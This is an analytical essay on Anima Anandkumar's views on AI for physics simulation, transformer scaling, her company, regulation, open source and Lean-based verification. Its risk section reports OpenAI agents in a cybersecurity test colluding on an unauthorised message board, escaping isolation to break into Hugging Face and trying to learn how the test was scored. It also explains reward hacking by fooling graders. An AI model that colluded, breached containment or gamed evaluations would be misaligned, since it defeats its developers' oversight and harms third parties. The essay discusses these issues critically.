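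Training data is also a problem. Anandkumar points out that solving Schrödinger's equation exactly for a molecule of about a hundred electrons would take current methods longer than the age of the universe, and that global climate models can't resolve clouds. A fast simulator would be most valuable for problems like these, but nobody can compute exact solutions to train it on. She proposes training with the mixture of coarse simulations, fine simulations and physics constraints described earlier, plus real measurements. The plan is sensible, but researchers have to check the resulting model against experiments before it can replace any.

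She would also rather replace conventional solvers than add a learned correction to them. She says such hybrids are slower, need more data and typically aren't differentiable, which makes them less useful for design. However, Google's NeuralGCM, a hybrid weather and climate model that she cites, is differentiable, and its medium-range forecasts were competitive with the best of its time.

### Mathematics and her forecasts

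Anandkumar told New India Abroad that truly unsolved and complex problems would remain the domain of human experts for some time. She gave no date, but in mathematics the forecast failed within about two years. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) describes two proofs checked by software. One is of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and the other settles a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. People were still involved, but one author said he did not yet fully understand his own proof, which makes it hard to call that problem the domain of human experts.

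The proofs also count against Anandkumar's suggestion in the essay that the early successes of purely data-driven AI may be due to luck, or to problems that lie close to the training data. She gives no way to tell how close is too close, so one could explain away almost any success this way. The explanation is implausible for the Riemann hypothesis, which had no earlier proof to imitate.

On the other hand, the proofs fit her view that testing is the bottleneck. In mathematics a computer can easily check a finished proof, and this is where AI has made some of its most striking discoveries. Anandkumar had written that errors can build up catastrophically over a long chain of reasoning unless a program such as the proof checker Lean verifies each step. No comparable check exists for a new battery or drug, and proving theorems faster doesn't make a clinical trial cheaper.

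At the Hindustan Times summit on 12 November 2026, she predicted that consequential breakthroughs would come from scientific discoveries in the next few years, with AI connecting several disciplines, according to the newspaper's *Frontier language models, 'autonomous AI scientist', and more* (2026). In *Junk LLM obsession and use AI to better understand the world* (2026), the newspaper called her remarks "a sharp corrective" to the industry's obsession with chatbots and autonomous agents. The headline doesn't put "junk LLM obsession" in quotation marks, so the phrase may not be hers. Her forecast is more optimistic than her 2025 forecast, but it will be hard to score because she didn't specify a field or what would count as consequential.

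### The context-length claim

One could try to supply the physics that language models lack by training the same kind of network on physical data. Most language models are transformers, which take in a sequence of tokens. In text, tokens are words or parts of words. The number of tokens a transformer can take in at once is its context length. With full attention, it compares every token with every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons.

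Anandkumar thinks this rules out transformers for industrial simulation. In an August 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*, she said that a few hundred grid points in each dimension would mean a context length of hundreds of billions or even a trillion, and that for a transformer at that scale "all of the world's compute will not be enough".

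The arithmetic depends on what "a few hundred" means. With three dimensions of space and one of time,

- 300 points in each gives 300⁴ ≈ 8 × 10⁹, or 8 billion;
- 600 points in each gives 600⁴ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹¹, or 130 billion;
- 1,000 points in each gives 1,000⁴ = 10¹², or a trillion.

At 600 points per dimension, full attention means about 1.7 × 10²² comparisons in every layer. Suppose the network has 50 layers and describes each point with 1,000 numbers, so one comparison takes about 4,000 operations. One pass through the data then takes about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about a year to do them. Training takes many passes, so she is right that full attention on every grid point is hopeless.

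But engineers can avoid this in several ways, most commonly by patching, in which the network treats a block of neighbouring points as one token. With blocks 10 points wide in all four dimensions, 130 billion points become 13 million tokens. The number of comparisons falls by a factor of 100 million, which cuts the computing time from a year to about a third of a second. Patching loses detail, because each token represents 10,000 points with only 1,000 numbers. That is easy for a smooth flow but harder for one full of small eddies.

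The loss from compression may be smaller than one would expect. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Rozet, Ohana and colleagues (2025) compressed simulations before training a network to predict how they develop, and found that accuracy held up well even at a compression of about a thousandfold. Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* (2025) describes this paper and other work by the research group Polymathic AI. The first FourCastNet, from Anandkumar's own team, grouped its map into patches of 8 × 8 points.

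Sparse attention keeps the individual points but makes fewer comparisons. If each point attends only to those in line with it along the four axes, it needs about 2,400 comparisons instead of 130 billion. In windowed attention, each point attends only to its neighbours, and information travels further with every layer. This suits many physical problems, since a disturbance takes time to spread. TWIML AI's *Recurrence and Attention for Long-Context Transformers with Jacob Buckman* (2025) covers windowed attention and recurrent designs, whose computation grows only in proportion to input length.

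A simulator can also work through time one step at a time. FourCastNet predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that forecast as its next input. In the example with 600 points, working in steps cuts the context from 130 billion points to 216 million.

The claim is correct for full attention over raw grid points, but it doesn't show that transformers can't simulate physics at scale. Neural operators do have an advantage, because a Fourier layer connects every point to every other without comparing them in pairs, and the computation it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. This makes it practical to keep the full grid, which is useful when the fine detail matters.

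Anandkumar's other reason for doubting that the language-model recipe will carry over is that data is scarce. According to Latent Space, public datasets in many of these fields have only tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. She still wants a single large model for many kinds of physics, and she has started a company to build it.

### Accelerated Understanding

Anandkumar and her husband, Benedikt Jenik, founded Accelerated Understanding in San Francisco in early 2024 and unveiled its model on 25 August 2026. The company offers AI simulation to engineers, starting with the semiconductor and energy industries. She told Business Standard that it was already working with chip makers, whose products get harder to cool as they pack more transistors into less space, but declined to name them.

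The company's headline claim, which Dastin reported for Reuters in *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026), is that in tests its model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about 5 million times what the flagship models of Anthropic and Google can typically take. A number at a grid point carries much less information than a word, so the difference is less dramatic than that ratio suggests. Pressure, temperature and three components of velocity, on a grid with 1,000 points in each of four dimensions, already make 5 trillion numbers. Handling that many is a considerable feat of engineering, since they don't fit in one machine's memory, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are correct.

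Summify's *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt*, a machine-made summary of a talk by the two founders, reports that they have trained models with up to a trillion weights and don't use patches. It also reports that one model trained on several areas of physics did better than equally large models trained on one area each. If so, the benefit of mixed training that Anandkumar had described for her much smaller model at Caltech also holds at a much larger scale. The founders can ease the shortage of training data by generating more with conventional solvers, but the model may then learn the solvers' errors.

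None of these figures shows how far the model's results differ from a trusted solver's or from laboratory measurements, and a customer who hopes to skip experiments would need to know that first. The catheter and the weather forecasts, which often come up when she discusses the company, came from earlier research with smaller, specialised models.

Anandkumar has a commercial interest in the argument, since a manufacturer who believes that language models can't do the hard part of science is more likely to become a customer of her company. She was already saying in August 2023 that "we cannot escape physics", so the business doesn't explain why she holds the view. But the *Daedalus* essay ends by recommending a foundation model for physics built on neural operators, which her company was then developing. The biographical note lists her posts at Caltech, NVIDIA and Amazon but not the company,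 which was not yet publicly known, so readers couldn't know that she stood to profit from the recommendation.

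## 2025–2026: her views on AI risk, regulation and trust

Anandkumar has said far less about the dangers of AI than about its uses in science. Her fullest answers about the dangers are in *AI in Scientific Discovery & Ethics*, an early 2025 interview with Nasscom, India's software industry association. The host, Sangeeta Gupta, raised doomsday scenarios and asked what worried Anandkumar about AI beyond her own work. Anandkumar answered that AI had always been "an open-source revolution" and that she worried about "regulators getting it very wrong". She didn't say whether AI might escape human control.

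Her other remarks on risk concern more familiar problems. In 2023 she told ACM ByteCast that it was "disturbing" how easily misinformation spreads. She was working with Mike Alvarez, a political scientist at Caltech, on ways to test language models for bias, toxicity and falsehood. Such testing is hard because people may type almost anything. In Caltech's *Anima Anandkumar Appointed to UN Scientific Advisory Board*, an interview about her new post, she complained of "fearmongering" in the media and asked for a discussion grounded in science.

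Searches turned up no comment from her on three of the best-known disputes about AI risk, though she may have posted about them on social media:

- the 2023 open letter that, as Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains, asked for a six-month halt to training models larger than GPT-4;
- SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models;
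- the argument over human extinction that followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation post in September 2026, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes.

Her name is not among the 228 on an *Open Letter* asking California's governor to veto SB 1047, but that doesn't mean she supported the bill.

### The warnings of 2026

Some of the warnings come from leading AI researchers. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, had long expected the technology to develop fairly gradually and safely. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". In November he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, according to Forbes Australia. Geoffrey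 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

The worry starts with training, which rewards a model for a high score. A model can get one by doing the task well or by fooling the grader. If the grader can't tell the difference, training strengthens both behaviors.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

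Anandkumar's request for scientific framing is partly fair, because the extinction odds that Axios quotes, from 10% to well above 20%, are judgements, not measurements. But the break-in did happen, and it shows that a large group of agents can work together against their developer's intentions and get past the barriers around them, though not that AI could take over the world. Anandkumar probably made her remark about fearmongering before the September debate, since she was on the UN board by August, so one can't read it as a reply to Christiano.

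She also told Nasscom that nuclear weapons are a bad analogy for AI, because AI is not "one specific technology" and its uses extend across all of science. A single rule for a weather model and a chatbot would make little sense, but that is a reason to have several rules rather than none, and governments already treat hospital isotopes, power stations and warheads differently. AI is also harder to control than nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs scarce material that inspectors can track, while anyone can copy a file.

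### General intelligence

Gupta also asked whether AGI or superintelligence was near, and what it would do to humanity. Anandkumar instead discussed what should count as AGI. She said there is "no AGI without understanding the physical world", because AI has to serve people who live in it, and that chatbots make many of their logical mistakes because they lack experience of the physical world.

She was also sceptical of the models' test results. Olympiad problems follow a fairly regular design, so a developer can generate many similar ones and train on them, and a good score is then weak evidence of how the model would do on something new. She preferred tests that add an irrelevant rhyme or piece of poetry to a mathematics problem. A person ignores the addition, but she said the models became "completely confused". This is a good way to detect shallow pattern-matching, though she gave no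 figures and conceded that the models were improving. She was speaking well before the AI-assisted proofs of 2026.

Her definition is reasonable, since engineering and much of science require physical understanding, but it isn't relevant to the risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed to understand computers and networks, and a system could do great damage through such break-ins without being able to predict how air flows over a wing.

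### Regulating models by size

Anandkumar objected to the argument that governments should regulate AI models above a certain size because they are probably dangerous. She said that more efficient training keeps reducing the model size needed for a given task, and that a larger model may simply be more useful.

The laws measure size by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a language model, a common estimate is

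training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 covers a multiplication and an addition to produce the answer, and about twice as much work to calculate how to adjust each weight. The European Union draws its line at 10²⁵ operations and California at 10²⁶. For example,

- 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens give 6 × 10²⁴, below both lines;
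- 300 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens give 3.6 × 10²⁵, above the European line only;
- 1 trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens give 1.2 × 10²⁶, above both.

European law presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer then has to evaluate the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires developers above its threshold to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue over $500 million have further duties.

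Recent evidence supports her objection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's threshold therefore excludes some of the most capable models, and it will exclude more as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell fivefold each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 2 × 10²⁵ next year and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below the European threshold too.

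Opponents of SB 1047 made a related point about cost, since the bill's threshold also depended on how much training cost. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* argues that computing gets cheaper so fast that a competitor could train a model six months later and escape the rules. A threshold based only on the number of operations avoids that problem, but smaller companies cross it as computing gets cheaper.

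These arguments don't apply to rules triggered by something other than compute. A government could require capability tests or reports of serious incidents for models of any size. European law already lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it, so compute serves there as a first filter.

Anandkumar also wants rules that don't favour big companies, but her two requests conflict. A size threshold is crude, but it exempts nearly every university and start-up. Training the first FourCastNet took 64 graphics processors about 16 hours. That is at most about 10²¹ operations, a ten-thousandth of the European limit. If a regulator replaced the threshold with tests of ability, somebody would have to decide which small developers must take them and who pays.

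She told Nasscom that some recent attempts at regulation would make open source "untenable in some cases". She did not name any law, or any project that a law had stopped, so she gave less evidence than she asks of people who warn about AI.

### What open source gives and what it risks

FourCastNet is her best example of the benefits. In December 2025, on a conference panel released as the Pioneers of AI episode *AI's journey from the lab to the marketplace*, she said her team had released the model under the permissive Apache licence. Start-ups built on it, and countries with little forecasting capacity of their own could adapt it to local data. She told Caltech that India was using AI weather models to predict the monsoon, which determines when farmers plant. She also wants openly available models for languages other than English, and told the panel that open development "can't be all done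 in China".

Her historical argument is weaker. She told Nasscom that ChatGPT grew out of open datasets, published research and code that companies such as NVIDIA had released. That is broadly right, but it shows that openness speeds up progress, which would not reassure someone worried about how fast AI is advancing.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* makes the safety case more directly. Its signatories accept that people can misuse open models, but say that people can misuse closed ones too, and that outside scrutiny finds faults a company might miss or hide. The Hugging Face break-in supports the point about closed models, since OpenAI had not released the model behind those agents.

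The main objection is that nobody can recall released weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, correct faults or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, scrutiny may reveal a fault, but anyone with a copy can keep using the old version. They can also train away the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

This hardly matters for a weather model, because a better forecast gives an attacker little help. It matters more for some of her other work. She told the panel that her team had trained a language model on the genomes of bacteria and viruses, partly to predict new variants of concern. A good enough model of that kind might help a laboratory prepare for a dangerous variant, but it might also help someone make one. Whether to release a model's weights therefore has to depend on what that model can do, and the success of FourCastNet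 doesn't settle the question for other models.

The fight over SB 1047 was largely about this problem. CalChamber (2024), California's main business lobby, objected that the bill would make developers liable even when a stranger bypassed a model's safeguards, and would require them to be able to shut a model down. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that programmers wouldn't build on a model that might be shut down. The final text limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, which addressed much of her concern. The liability objection was harder to address, because a developer who gives away a model's weights can't supervise what people do with them.

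The 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it required no licence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought a model's size and cost were poor indicators of its danger.

### Physical laws and laboratory tests

Anandkumar's approach to safety is to build systems that people have good reason to trust. She told ACM ByteCast that for robotic surgery "a few test cases" would convince nobody and that engineers should be able to prove a system does what they expect. Her project with the surgeon Andrew Hung began with an AI that watches trainees operate on 3D-printed tissue and gives them feedback, so its mistakes harm no patient. She recommends this approach generally, starting with uses where mistakes do little harm and then moving to riskier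 ones.

In science she relies on what she calls the guardrails of physics. If a model has to obey conservation laws, she told Nasscom, even its mistakes will be physically possible. This rules out some absurd outputs, such as a forecast in which air vanishes. But a forecast can conserve mass and energy and still show a hurricane hitting Texas when it will actually hit Florida. Physical validity also doesn't prevent misuse, since an accurate simulation of a harmful device obeys the same laws.

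She therefore wants physical tests as well. Her team tried its drone controller in a wind tunnel with very turbulent air, and printed the catheter and tested it with bacteria. Such tests catch errors that the simulation and its equations share. But they cover only the conditions that somebody thought to try, so she is also interested in proof.

### LeanDojo and TorchLean

Lean is a proof checker and programming language in which people write mathematical statements and their proofs. Writing these proofs is slow. In *LeanDojo* (2023), Kaiyu Yang, Anandkumar and colleagues released tools that let a language model do some of the work.

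The tools first extract training data from nearly 100,000 theorems in Lean's library, recording what remained to be proved at each step, what the human author did next and which earlier theorems the step used. They then let a model try its own steps, using what remains to be proved to look up theorems that may help and suggest a step. Lean either rejects the step or shows what is left. Today's systems do far better than the team's model, which proved about half of the test theorems, but only about a quarter when each proof needed a theorem that no training proof had used.

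The language model in this arrangement doesn't have to be reliable, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. But Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, so it will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

LeanDojo uses a neural network to find proofs. Anandkumar discussed TorchLean on Latent Space in August 2026. It lets people write a neural network inside Lean, in the style of the popular PyTorch software, and then prove limits on the network's output. The podcast's hosts suggest using TorchLean for a network that helps control a fusion reactor.

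A made-up controller shows what such a proof involves. It reads a temperature *x*, on some scale, and sets a heater to

*y* = max(0, 2*x* − 0.5) + max(0, 1 − *x*)

Suppose *x* is always between 0.4 and 0.6, and the heater must stay below 1.5. The first term then lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6, so *y* lies between 0.7 and 1.3. This proves that the heater stays below 1.5 for every reading in the range. Testing individual readings could not prove this, because there are infinitely many of them.

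The true range is narrower. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the formula simplifies to *y* = *x* + 0.5, so *y* never goes above 1.1. The first calculation gave 1.3 because it let both terms reach their maximum together, even though one rises as the other falls. If the limit were 1.2, the controller would be safe, but this method could not prove it. In a large network, these overestimates build up from layer to layer, and removing them takes a lot of computation.

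The proof also doesn't cover readings outside the range. At *x* = 1.2, the heater goes to 1.9. The proof doesn't show that the thermometer works, that 1.5 is a safe limit or that the controller is any good, since one that always outputs zero would also pass, so engineers have to establish those things separately. For a reactor, they would also need to prove or test how the plasma responds to the controller.

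### Agents without a governing equation

Anandkumar told ACM ByteCast that working on surgery, cars and drones would help bring "trustworthy AI in all domains". Her methods don't carry over well to general-purpose agents such as those that attacked Hugging Face. Guardrails based on physics would not have stopped them, because stealing a password breaks no law of physics. Laboratory tests are also less informative for such agents than for a catheter, which behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. An agent that works out how its test is scored can aim at the score.

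Proving that an agent is safe poses a different difficulty. For the heater, "safe" means a number below 1.5, but nobody has a formula for "does not deceive its user" or "stays within the spirit of its instructions", and an agent's input can be any text. We could infer almost nothing about what an agent does over several hours with internet access from a bound on the numbers its last layer produces.

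Proof can still help with the software around an agent. Engineers can write an exact rule for which files the agent may open or which computers it may contact, and prove that a program enforces the rule. An agent that writes code can also supply a Lean proof that the code meets a specification. These protections depend on people choosing the right rule and on the hardware and the rest of the system behaving as the proof assumes. They also limit the agent's actions without improving its aims.

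Anandkumar's remarks to Nasscom about guardrails concerned scientific models. She said she felt "much better" about those because it is natural to check them against the physical world. The same reasoning suggests feeling worse about systems that lack such a check, but she didn't draw that conclusion.

### Universities, companies and the United Nations

At the 2025 panel, the host, Rana el Kaliouby, said industry now releases 90% of frontier models and attracts 70% of new PhDs in the field. Daphne Koller, who founded the drug-discovery company insitro, thought the biggest recent inventions had come from industrial research. Anandkumar described the relationship between universities and industry as a collaboration in which universities find the hard problems, as Caltech did with weather and fusion, and companies supply the engineering and scale. She said computing power was the main bottleneck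 for open models, and she wanted more supercomputers for universities and national laboratories.

Her career supports this view, since FourCastNet needed Caltech, NVIDIA and a national laboratory. She called moving between academia and industry "seamless". El Kaliouby pointed out that MIT had made her own start-up cut most of its ties to the university because of conflicts of interest. Koller wanted universities to relax such rules. The rules can be clumsy, but they exist for cases like Anandkumar's. The programme named the other two panellists' companies but left out hers, as did the biographical note in *Daedalus*.

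El Kaliouby ended by asking each panellist for one principle that nobody should compromise on. The transcript's speaker labels are muddled, but Anandkumar apparently answered "innovation", while Koller chose human wellbeing and Raquel Urtasun, who runs a self-driving truck company, chose safety. A one-word answer is weak evidence of Anandkumar's views, but it fits what she had told Nasscom.

By August 2026 she had joined the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, whose 15 members advise on science and technology in general. She told Caltech that she wanted to work on AI for weather, climate, food and disease, to support models in local languages, and to keep regulation from obstructing open source. Above all she wanted "scientists in the room" when governments make decisions about AI. She has also joined an AI advisory board for the Estonian government.

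A separate UN panel of 40 experts assesses the opportunities and risks of AI. Its members began a three-year term in February 2026 and will report every year, as Minkara explains on a United Nations site. Anandkumar's board is broader and can only advise. Including scientists won't by itself produce agreement about the risks, either. Her fellow board members include Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter calling SB 1047 the bare minimum.
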